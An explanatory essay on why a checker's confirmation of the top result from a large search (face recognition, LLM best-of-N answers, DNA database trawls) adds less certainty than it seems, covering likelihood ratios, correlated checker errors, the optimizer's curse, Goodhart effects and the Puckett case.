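# Why Confirming the Best Result of a Huge Search Gives Unreliable Verification

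## Random outputs, top hits and what a check can tell you

Early in 2025, New York police used face recognition software to compare a still from a surveillance video with a database of mug shots. The search turned up Trevis Williams, and the victim of the crime then picked his photo out of a set of six. Williams was the wrong man. According to The New York Times (2025), he was eight inches taller than the person the victim had described, and location data from his phone put him about 12 miles away at the time.

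In many fields, a machine looks through a great many possibilities and a person examines what it returns. A fingerprint system compares a print from a crime scene with millions on file, and an examiner studies the closest matches. A language model writes a hundred answers to a question, a program keeps the one with the best score, and a person reads it. Here, a *search* is any process that scores many candidates and returns the highest-scoring one or few. The *scorer* is whatever ranks them, such as a matching algorithm, a set of software tests, or a model trained to predict which answers people will like. The *top hit* is the candidate ranked first, and the *checker* is the person or procedure that then examines it and accepts or rejects it.

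Police practice doesn't quite fit these definitions. The software produces a list of candidates, usually with the closest match first, and according to Garvie (2023), the officer who ran the search decides which photo, if any, is a likely match. In the Williams case, an examiner chose him from the software's results and wrote a report with a warning that he was only a possible match. He may not have been first on the list, but every face on such a list is there because it scored well for resemblance, so the problem with the top hit also applies to the others. The check that mattered was the victim's identification, which a police spokesman told the Times had established probable cause for the arrest.

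### Odds before and after a check

Three numbers determine how much a checker's "yes" should count. The *base rate* is the probability that a candidate is right before the checker looks at it. The other two are the share of right candidates the checker accepts and its *false-accept rate*, which is the share of wrong candidates it accepts.

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the candidate is right than if it is wrong. For an acceptance, it is the share of right candidates accepted divided by the false-accept rate. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), written for American judges, illustrates the idea with a shooting in which a chef is the suspect. The jury has to infer whether the eyewitness evidence is more likely if the chef pulled the trigger or if someone else did.

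Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a candidate are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Then

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

where the prior odds come from the base rate and the posterior odds are those after the check.

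If a checker accepts 95% of right candidates and 5% of wrong ones, its acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 19. When half the candidates are right, acceptance raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, so an accepted candidate is 95% likely to be right. When only a tenth are right, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 19 to 9, which gives an accepted candidate a 68% chance of being right. Out of 1,000 such candidates, the checker accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 95 of its 140 acceptances are correct.

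Suppose the candidates are top hits, and the checker relies on the same features as the scorer. A wrong candidate reaches the top largely because it has those features, so the checker accepts 60% of such candidates instead of 5%. It still accepts 95% of right candidates, so the likelihood ratio drops from 19 to about 1.6. The table gives the probability that an accepted candidate is right in each case.

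| | Checker accepts 5% of wrong candidates | Checker accepts 60% of wrong candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 50% | 95% | 61% |
| Base rate 10% | 68% | 15% |

Two different things can go wrong, and people often confuse them. Moving down a column changes only the base rate, so the check still multiplies the odds by 19 but starts from lower odds. Moving across a row changes the check itself. At a base rate of 10%, the checker with the raised false-accept rate moves the probability only from 10% to 15%, which hardly counts as verification.

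The remedies also differ. A second check of the same quality would raise the 68% to about 98% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. A second checker who relies on the same features does very little against shared error, because whatever misled the first will probably mislead the second.

A checker with a 60% false-accept rate can still help rule candidates out. It rejects 40% of wrong candidates and only 5% of right ones, so a rejection divides the odds that a candidate is right by eight. A candidate that started with a 50% chance of being right has only an 11% chance after a rejection. The high false-accept rate almost entirely affects the reliability of acceptances, which unfortunately are the verdicts people act on.

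### How the search changes the base rate

The table treats the base rate as given, but for a top hit the search has already done work on it. A high score is itself a piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of its own. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a study of how to choose among many answers from language models, gives the exact expression. If a fraction $p$ of all candidates is right, and $g_c(y)$ and $g_w(y)$ are the densities of the score $y$ among right and wrong candidates, then a candidate with score $y$ is right with odds

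$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{g_c(y)}{g_w(y)}$$

As the number of candidates grows, the top hit's chance of being right approaches the value of this expression at the very top of the score range, so it no longer matters how well the scorer separates right from wrong candidates in the middle of the range.

A search is often much more likely than a random draw to produce the right answer. A person drawn at random from a database of 12 million mug shots has about a one in 12 million chance of being the one sought. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the leading face recognition algorithms produced a correct match in 99.9% of searches on such a database, The New York Times reports, which leaves a checker very few errors to catch.

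That figure depends on who is in the database and how good the image is. New York police are supposed to search only people with an arrest in New York or New Jersey, so if the culprit has none, every face on the list belongs to the wrong person. Michael King, an expert who has advised federal law enforcement on the technology, told the Times that accuracy may drop significantly with the poor images common in real investigations.

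Elsewhere, top-scoring answers can be disappointing. Iyengar studied a score that combines the verdicts of many weak automatic judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest combined score gave 86–93% correct, against about 81% when choosing by the judges' plain accept-or-reject verdicts. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave only about 43% correct, below the 46–49% from a single call to one judge.

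A search may raise both the base rate and the false-accept rate, so an accepted top hit can be more or less trustworthy than an accepted random candidate. Suppose random candidates are right 10% of the time and the checker's false-accept rate on them is 5%. Suppose also that a search raises the base rate to 57%, but the false-accept rate on wrong top hits is 60%. An accepted random candidate and an accepted top hit are then equally likely to be right, at 68%. But the check added 58 percentage points for the random candidate and only 11 for the top hit. If the search were so good that 99% of top hits were right, an accepted top hit would be more than 99% likely to be right, but the check would have added less than one percentage point. The risk is that people credit the check for reliability that came from the search, and then rely on the check when the search was poor.

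### Why accuracy on random cases does not carry over

The same checker can have a false-accept rate of 5% on wrong candidates drawn at random and 60% on the wrong candidates a search ranks highest. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 wrong candidates are *lookalikes*, meaning they closely resemble the right one. The checker accepts 12 of the 20 lookalikes and 38 of the other 980, for a total of 50. Anyone who tests it on wrong candidates drawn at random will correctly report a false-accept rate of 5%. But a scorer that ranks by resemblance will put the 20 lookalikes ahead of the rest, and the checker accepts 60% of those.

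The 5% would carry over to top hits under *conditional independence*. This means that among wrong candidates, the scorer's verdict gives no information about the checker's, and the same holds among right candidates. The scorer and the checker can still agree most of the time, as any two accurate judges would, because both are usually right. But the condition fails if their mistakes tend to fall on the same candidates. When the condition holds, the likelihood ratios of the search and the check multiply. Otherwise, the second factor has to be the checker's likelihood ratio on top hits, which a test on random cases doesn't measure.

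Selection could also help, since a right candidate that scores well may be easier to recognize. But if a checker already accepts 95% of right candidates, that rate can rise by a factor of about 1.05 at most, while its false-accept rate could rise up to twentyfold.

In the 2025 law review article *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, Rouse applies this argument to eyewitnesses. When a witness recognizes someone in a photo, the best explanation is usually that the witness has seen that person before. After a face search, another possible explanation is that the person looks so much like the culprit that the witness can't tell them apart. Before face searches, police were very unlikely to show a witness an unrelated stranger who strongly resembled the culprit. The software now routinely finds such strangers because it is designed to find similar faces.

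Some courts have reasoned as if it made no difference how a candidate was found. In *Geiger v. State* (2017), a Maryland appeals court held that the reliability of a face search "does not matter", because the search only guides the investigator and the identification that counted was a comparison, made in court, of two licence photographs. This reasoning is reasonable for many kinds of lead. Rouse mentions that police have occasionally consulted psychics. A psychic's suspect is almost certainly innocent but has no special likeness to the culprit, so the witness's false-accept rate is unchanged, and most witnesses would presumably say no. A face search differs because it selects for resemblance, which is also what the witness judges. The court's reasoning requires the search result and the witness's judgment to be conditionally independent, given whether the suspect is guilty, and there is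 little reason to expect that with faces.

Measurements on language models confirm that a false-accept rate depends on both the checker and the source of the candidates. Iyengar checked programs with the fixed tests that come with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and used a longer set of tests to establish which programs were right. The fixed tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. If every right program passes, a pass multiplies the odds that a program is right by about 67 for the weak model and about 3 for the strong one. This difference arose without any search, just from changing the model that wrote the programs. Part of it is due to calibration. With reward models, which give a score instead of a pass or fail, the stronger model's wrong answers were no longer accepted more often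 once Iyengar reset the acceptance threshold for each model, but pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to reset.

The same study reports how often AI judges share mistakes. On MATH-500 problems, one call to a judge picked at random from eight accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, so the 60% in the worked example is not unreasonably high. If the judges had erred independently, about 15% of the wrong answers would have passed at least six of the eight, but a third of them did. A wrong answer that passes one judge is therefore more likely than the average wrong answer to pass another, so the judges' errors are not conditionally independent.

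*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing an automatic checker on mistakes made by the model whose work it will check, because testing it on mistakes from elsewhere measures the wrong thing. By the same logic, a checker of top hits needs testing on wrong top hits. Agreement between checkers can't replace that test. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) makes a similar point about forensic laboratories, where a second examiner sometimes repeats a comparison without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. A court would presumably learn mostly about repeatability from such a comparison, and much less about accuracy.

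Courts are starting to face this problem. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit go ahead, ruling that police may not arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). That leaves open what counts as corroboration, and in particular whether a witness who picks the same face provides any. The general question is how much a person's agreement should add to confidence in a candidate that a large search has already picked out, and what kind of check would add more.

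Case reports can show that the failure happens. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, count fourteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after face searches, at least seven of them following a photo lineup. But case reports can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many searches led to the right person. The New York department, for example, doesn't tally its successes and failures. Estimates of the rate have to come from statistical theory, which predicts how errors grow with the size of a search, and from experiments in which the researchers know the right answer. These experiments have tested eyewitnesses, fingerprint and face examiners, and people judging the selected output of language models.

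## How error grows with the number of candidates searched

A false-accept rate that sounds tiny can still produce many errors if a search applies it often enough. Suppose a search tests $N$ wrong candidates and accepts each with probability $q$. On average it accepts $Nq$ of them. If its errors are independent, it gets through the whole list without a mistake with probability $(1-q)^N$, so the chance of at least one false accept is

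$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With $q$ at 5%, a search through 100 wrong candidates accepts five on average, and the chance that it accepts at least one is 99.4%. With $q$ at one in a million, a search through 12 million mug shots of the wrong people accepts about 12. The average is $Nq$ whether or not the errors are independent, but the 99.4% figure assumes independence. If false accepts come in clusters, the chance of at least one is lower, but a search that accepts one wrong candidate then tends to accept several.

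This multiplication can apply to the check even though the checker examines only the top hit. Whether it does depends on what the scorer and the checker have in common. Suppose every candidate in the pool is wrong and the checker would accept 5% of them. If the scorer's ranking is unrelated to the checker's errors, the checker accepts the top hit 5% of the time, however large the pool. But if the scorer ranks candidates by exactly the features the checker looks for, the checker accepts the top hit whenever the pool contains anything it would accept. Eighteen wrong candidates bring that chance to 60%, the figure in the worked examples above, and 100 bring it to 99.4%. Most real checkers presumably fall between these extremes.

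### Many chances for a coincidence

People often misjudge $q$ because they calculate the probability of one particular coincidence when the search would have accepted any of a huge number. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that records 1,000 yes-or-no attributes of each person, such as whether they visited a certain place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, so they match five on average, and the system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

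An innocent person's probability of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about $3 \times 10^{-35}$. But there are about $7 \times 10^{32}$ ways to choose 15 attributes out of 1,000, and the system accepts a match on any of them. This raises an innocent person's chance of matching at least 15 to 0.0226%, so in a city of one million innocent people the system flags about 226.

Doubling the population would double the false alerts to about 452. Doubling the number of attributes, with the threshold still at 15, would raise false alerts to about 83,000, because an innocent person would then match ten attributes on average. Pollanen concludes that collecting more data on each person ruins such a system much faster than population growth does. The calculation treats the attributes as independent, but someone who often passes one crime scene probably passes others nearby, and this correlation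 makes high numbers of matches more common.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the $N$ candidates at the stricter level $\alpha/N$ to keep the chance of any false accept at most $\alpha$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false accept is at most $N \times \alpha/N = \alpha$, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep the chance of any false alert among a million people to 5%, the false alert rate per person has to be at most one in 20 million. In Pollanen's system, that means raising the threshold from 15 matches to 22.

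The stricter threshold also misses more guilty people. Suppose a guilty person matches 20 attributes on average, with the same kind of random variation as an innocent one. The threshold of 15 catches about 90% of guilty people, and the threshold of 22 only 36%.

Someone also has to show that the false-accept rate really is that low. By a common rule of thumb, a tester who sees no errors in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below $3/n$. Establishing a rate of one in 20 million would therefore take 60 million wrong candidates with no false accepts. A computer program can sometimes complete a test that large, but a human examiner can't. If a human checker shares the scorer's errors, nobody can show that the checker's false-accept rate is low enough for a very large search.

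### The optimizer's curse

Many searches score each candidate rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. The error is then the amount by which the best score overstates the true value of the candidate that received it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this error in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

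In the simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. The analyst's estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who always picks the top option expects 0.85 and gets zero. Because each estimate is unbiased, the overstatement comes entirely from picking the highest.

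Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that this isn't a peculiarity of the example. Let $\hat v_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $v_i$ its true value. Let $t$ be the option with the top estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_t - v_t \;\ge\; \hat v_t - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than $b$, and the right-hand one because no estimate is higher than that of $t$. The far-right expression is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased. So the top estimate is, on average, at least as high as that option's true value. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

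The overstatement grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. If every candidate is worth zero and the errors are standard normal, the top estimate averages 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million, growing roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $N$ candidates. At the same threshold, searching a million candidates produces a thousand times as many false accepts as searching 1,000, but the best score is only one and a half times as inflated.

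The average overstatement is largest when the options are equal in value. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, it falls to 0.54 and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, it falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports these figures. The original paper gave an overstatement of only 0.22 for −1, 0 and 1 because of a simulation error. The overstatement therefore shrinks more slowly as the options' values spread apart than the original paper suggested.

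### How much of the top score is real

In any search worth running, the candidates differ in quality. The simplest way to represent this is to write each score as a sum,

$$S = T + E$$

where $T$ is the candidate's true quality and $E$ is the scorer's error. Suppose that they are independent and that both are normal with mean zero and variance one. Then they have identical distributions and enter the sum in the same way, so a given total can't come more from one than from the other on average:

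$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[E \mid S=s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The variance of the score is two, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. The best score among 1,000 candidates is therefore $\sqrt{2} \times 3.24 = 4.58$ on average. Half of that, 2.29, is true quality, and the other half is error that happened to favor the candidate.

| Candidates searched | Average top score | Average true quality of the top hit | Average true quality of the best candidate |
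|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Candidates in this model have an average quality of zero, so searching helps a great deal, and a larger search helps more. The proportion of error stays at one half however large the search is, but the amount of error grows with the size of the search.

If the variances differ, the share of the top score that comes from true quality is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the score. This share is 80% when the error's standard deviation is half that of true quality, and 10% when it is three times that of true quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this split for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that tests best. Animal breeders use the same equation to predict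 how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

The split also suggests correcting the top score by multiplying it by the truthful share. Smith and Winkler recommend a general version of this correction, which uses Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. The method works if the analyst knows roughly how large the errors are. An analyst who overestimates the scorer's accuracy will correct too little and still be disappointed.

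Often a candidate, such as a suspect in a crime, is simply right or wrong. To model this, suppose a candidate is right only if its true quality is above 3. About one random candidate in 740 is right, compared with about 16% of candidates that score 4.58, the average for the best of 1,000. The top hit is therefore more than a hundred times as likely to be right as a random candidate, but it is still probably wrong. A checker who repeats the scorer's error will see 4.58 again and accept the candidate, while a new measurement with an unrelated error would average 2.29.

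### When very large errors are less rare

So far we have assumed normally distributed errors, which makes extreme errors very rare. If quality and error are both standard normal, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than from an average candidate with an error of 10. The probability density of the first combination is $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times that of the second.

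A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of an extreme value falls off more slowly than exponentially. If the errors have a heavy tail and true quality doesn't, a very high score is more likely to come from an enormous error than from a good candidate with a moderate error. A score that high is then almost no evidence about quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for cases where error and true quality are independent. If errors are heavy-tailed and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the tails of the errors are lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of candidates above the threshold rises without limit.

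El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compared several kinds of error. When errors and true quality were both normally distributed, the quality of the selected candidates kept rising as selection became stricter. They also studied candidates whose true quality was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For these candidates, exponential errors gave an intermediate result, in which quality rose and then levelled off. With errors that followed a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, quality rose at first, then fell sharply and ended at the same level as with no selection.

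*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a wide range of error distributions and showed that the decline can be hard to predict. The paper simulated searches of up to 512 candidates with errors from Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as a parameter called the degrees of freedom increases. With between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the true quality of the top hit peaked and then fell, whether the score tracked quality loosely or closely. With 30 degrees of freedom, true quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall there too.

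The result of a search of $N$ candidates depends almost entirely on how the scorer behaves in the top $1/N$ of scores. A defect that affects only the top one in 10,000 hardly matters until the search reaches several thousand candidates, so a good result from a search of 500 does not guarantee a good result from a search of a million. A test on random candidates would be even less likely to reveal the defect.

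Even when scores correlate strongly with quality overall, the top-scoring candidate can be poor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure that underestimated how much users' tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true user satisfaction. The highest-scoring version scored 61,099 but had a true value of only 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. They stress that this is a toy model, and it mainly shows that such a failure is possible.

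Search can also fail without heavy tails if errors are larger for some candidates than for others. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal and their size depends on true quality, a large enough search selects a candidate from the quality level where errors are largest. If errors are largest for bad candidates, the top-scoring candidate eventually becomes worse than a random pick as the search grows. In their simulations of this situation, one of the scorers that failed still ranked ordinary candidates fairly well, with a rank accuracy of 0.828.

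Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when the trouble starts for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers are normal with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at a search size of roughly

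$$N^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of one. The crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, and at about seven if it is 1.5. The formula is a leading-order approximation, but it shows how sensitive a search can be to a modest difference in spread. Such a difference could plausibly arise because there are usually many more ways to be wrong than right.

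Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about the tails of the errors. But the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues say that errors in practice seem to violate this condition. Experiments have found both steady improvement and decline as the search grows.

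### Better choices and believable scores

Selecting the best-scoring candidate is still better than picking one at random, even though its score is inflated. In the normal model, the best-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an average quality of 2.29, while a random candidate has an average of zero. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, makes the similar point that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and the decision itself may still be good.

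The objection is correct under fairly broad conditions. Gui and colleagues show that a larger search never lowers the expected quality of the top hit if the errors are independent of quality and have a log-concave distribution, such as a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the objection is only partly correct, because a moderate search may give a better result than either a random pick or a very large search.

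If some scores are much noisier than others, picking the highest can be a mistake. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. The other nine have labels with a lot of random noise, the highest of which is 60. All nine actually hold 45 coins, so picking the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50. Correcting each label for its own noise before comparing them would avoid this mistake.

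A search can choose a good candidate and still greatly overstate its score. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*. They took eight configurations of one language model, with different prompts and settings, and simulated picking the most accurate on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they tested each configuration on a separate set of eight questions, the winner's true accuracy was on average only 2.54 percentage points below that of the best configuration. But its reported score was 18.87 points above the best configuration's true accuracy, and therefore more than 21 points above its own.

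The overstatement shrank when they scored all eight configurations on the same 64 questions. The reported score was 3.09 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration, and the chosen configuration was only 0.44 points less accurate than the best one. Each configuration had eight times as many questions as before, which made its score less noisy. Sharing the questions also helps because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together and has less effect on which configuration wins. Smith and Winkler had made the same observation about estimates that share a source of error, such as several plans for one oil field that all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there.

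The shared error is harmless here because it affects every candidate alike, but testing on separate data won't necessarily expose an error that favours particular candidates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a theoretical model that is accurate and calibrated on average, yet whose top recommendation delivers none of the predicted benefit. This happens even when the analyst uses one part of the data to choose and another to evaluate, because the optimization leads to a region with few data points, where the model is least accurate.

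For some purposes, a good choice is enough. A company that picks the best of eight prompts loses little if the winner's test score was inflated, as long as it doesn't promise customers that score. By contrast, although the man at the top of a face search may well be a better suspect than a New Yorker picked at random, an arrest depends on whether he is the person in the video.

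## The dispute over DNA database searches

Forensic statisticians have argued since the early 1990s about whether a DNA match is weaker evidence when it comes from a database search. More comparisons mean more chances for a coincidental match, which suggests that it is. But several leading statisticians reply, with sound mathematics, that the search makes the evidence slightly stronger.

A DNA profile records the lengths of stretches of DNA at certain places on the genome, called markers. Unrelated people often have the same lengths at a few markers but very rarely at all of them. The *random match probability* is the chance that a random person from some population has the same profile as the crime scene sample. If the laboratory makes no mistakes, this is the false-accept rate $q$ for one innocent person.

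In *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, Donnelly and Friedman (1999) contrast two ways of arriving at a match. In what they call a confirmation case, the police test the DNA of someone whom other evidence has already made a suspect. If he left the sample, his profile is certain to match, and if he didn't, it matches with probability $q$. Neither side disputes that the match has a likelihood ratio of $1/q$. In a trawl case, the police have no suspect. They compare the sample with every profile in a database, and the one person who matches becomes the suspect.

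### Reasons to discount the match

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, addressed DNA database searches in two reports. The first, published in 1992, objected that a search tests many hypotheses instead of one chosen in advance. It recommended that police use the match only to find a suspect. The laboratory would then compare further markers, and the jury would hear only the match probability for those markers.

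Suppose a search of 100,000 profiles finds a man whose profile has a random match probability of one in 10 million, and he then matches at new markers with a probability of one in a million. The probability of both matches is one in 10 trillion, but the jury would hear only one in a million. Donnelly and Friedman object that leaving out the first match discards good evidence, and that there is sometimes too little of the crime sample left for a second test. Still, the one in a million figure needs no correction for the search, because being selected for his first set of markers gives an innocent man no better chance of matching at the second.

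Instead of a retest, the second committee in 1996 proposed correcting the random match probability by multiplying it by the number of profiles in the database. It compared a search to repeated coin tossing. If 20 tossed coins all land heads, a one-in-a-million result, the coins are probably biased. But anyone who repeats the experiment often enough will eventually get 20 heads from fair coins. Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, illustrates this with a card trick. A magician who sets a card aside before you name the ten of diamonds, and then shows that the card is the ten of diamonds, has done something more impressive than finding the card by looking through the whole deck.

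Anders Stockmarr, a statistician at the University of Copenhagen, rejected the coin argument but defended the same correction in 1999. He compared the hypothesis that the source of the sample is someone in the database with the hypothesis that it is someone outside. Suppose exactly one of $N$ profiles matches. If the source is in the database, his own profile must match and the other $N-1$ must not, which has probability $(1-q)^{N-1}$. If the source is outside, any of the $N$ could be the one that matches by chance, so the probability is $Nq(1-q)^{N-1}$. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of

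$$\frac{1}{Nq}$$

which is the strength of an ordinary match divided by the size of the database.

### Reasons to count it in full

Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*, object that this answers a question courts don't ask. The jury has to decide about one person, not everyone in the database, and the evidence is that he matched and the others didn't.

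If he is the source, the probability of that evidence is again $(1-q)^{N-1}$. If he isn't, the source can't be anyone else in the database, because that person would have matched too. So the source is outside, and the suspect matched by chance. Suppose that $U$ people outside the database could have left the sample, and that everyone inside and outside was equally likely to have done so before the search. The likelihood ratio is then

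$$\frac{1}{q}\left(1+\frac{N-1}{U}\right)$$

This is never less than $1/q$. It is slightly more because the search has excluded $N-1$ other people, and it grows with the size of the database.

An extreme case supports this view. If a database held everyone on earth and exactly one profile matched, that person would certainly be the source, laboratory errors aside. Yet the match would be worthless as evidence under the reasoning about chance matches, because a search of everyone was bound to produce one. Balding and Donnelly also imagine a defence lawyer whose client matched after an ordinary investigation. The lawyer could demand a search of every available database and, if no one else matched, argue that the search had weakened the case.

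Donnelly and Friedman point out that when the database is larger than $1/q$, Stockmarr's ratio falls below one, so the only person to match could claim that the match helps to clear him. The ratio is correct. A search of a database that large would, on average, turn up at least one chance match besides the source, so a single match makes it less likely that the source is in the database at all. But the match still makes this particular person more likely to be the source.

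They also change the coin example. Someone throws a coin known to be biased into a piggy bank, and a tester takes out a handful and tosses each coin 20 times. One lands heads every time and the others about half the time. The ordinary results from the other coins don't weaken the evidence that this coin is the biased one. Unlike in the committee's example, a biased coin is certainly in the bank, just as somebody certainly left the DNA.

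### The Puckett case

In 1972 someone murdered Diana Sylvester, a 22-year-old nurse in San Francisco. Police reopened the case in 2003 and ran DNA from the scene against California's database of 338,000 convicted sex offenders and violent criminals. The only match was John Puckett, who had been convicted of rape in 1977. According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), Puckett let detectives take a fresh sample, it matched the one on file, and they arrested him. The second test could have exposed a mix-up over whose profile was in the database, but not a coincidence, because an innocent man whose markers happened to match would have matched again.

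The jury heard that a random person had a one in 1.1 million chance of matching. The defence wanted to tell them that the figure for a search of 338,000 people was about one in three:

$$Nq = \frac{338{,}000}{1{,}100{,}000} \approx 0.31$$

The judge called that number "essentially irrelevant" and excluded it. He also barred the defence from mentioning that a database search had identified Puckett. The jury convicted him, with no other physical evidence linking him to the murder.

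The one-in-three figure is the average number of chance matches in a search of 338,000 people who are all innocent. The chance of at least one such match is slightly lower, at 26%. The one-in-three figure is easy to misread as the chance that Puckett was innocent.

Under the 1992 rule, the jury would probably have heard no DNA evidence, because testing had used up the sample and left none for testing a second set of markers. The 1996 correction gives the match a likelihood ratio of 3.25, which is weak evidence. Balding and Donnelly's analysis gives a ratio of at least 1.1 million.

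### The same answer by two routes

The two ratios differ by a factor of more than 300,000, but they lead to the same conclusion about Puckett when each is combined with the right prior odds. Suppose that before the search the killer was equally likely to be any of 2,338,000 men, 338,000 of them in the database and 2 million outside it.

| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
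|---|---|---|---|
| Puckett is the source | 1 to 2,337,999 | 1,286,000 | 0.55 |
| The source is in the database | 0.169 | 3.25 | 0.55 |

The hypothesis that the killer is one of the 338,000 men in the database has much higher prior odds than the hypothesis that he is Puckett. After the search the two hypotheses are equivalent, because Puckett is the only man in the database who could be the source. If every man was equally likely to be the source before the search, the posterior odds are $1/(Uq)$, which is 1.1 million divided by 2 million, or 0.55. That is a probability of 35%.

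The 35% depends heavily on the assumed prior. If each man in a database of violent offenders was ten times as likely to be the killer as a man outside it, the probability rises to 85%. Evidence against someone outside the database lowers the probability. The lead suspect in the original investigation, Robert Baker, had escaped from a mental hospital and matched the landlady's description of the killer. If the prior gave Baker a 50% chance of guilt and divided the rest equally, the probability that Puckett was the source would be 20%. The judge also kept the evidence about Baker from the jury.

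Meester and Sjerps (2003) argue in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy and the two-stain problem* that likelihood ratios cause the confusion and that concentrating on posterior odds helps resolve it. They compare the database dispute to a puzzle about a crime with two perpetrators, for which Sjerps (2008) gives figures in *Forensic Statistics*. Each perpetrator leaves a bloodstain, and the police catch a man who matches stain A, which has a match probability of one in a million. The likelihood ratio is about a million for the claim that he left stain A and only half a million for the claim that he was one of the two perpetrators, because a perpetrator was equally likely to have left the other stain. But the second claim was twice as probable before the match, so the posterior odds are the same.

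The choice of ratio still matters in court, because an expert reports the ratio and leaves the prior to the jury. A juror who thinks it fair to start from even odds and hears "one in 1.1 million" will conclude that Puckett is about a million times more likely to be the source than not. A juror who starts from one in 2.3 million and hears a ratio of 3.25 will put the odds at about one in 700,000. Both conclusions are badly wrong because each juror has combined a prior with a ratio that doesn't go with it.

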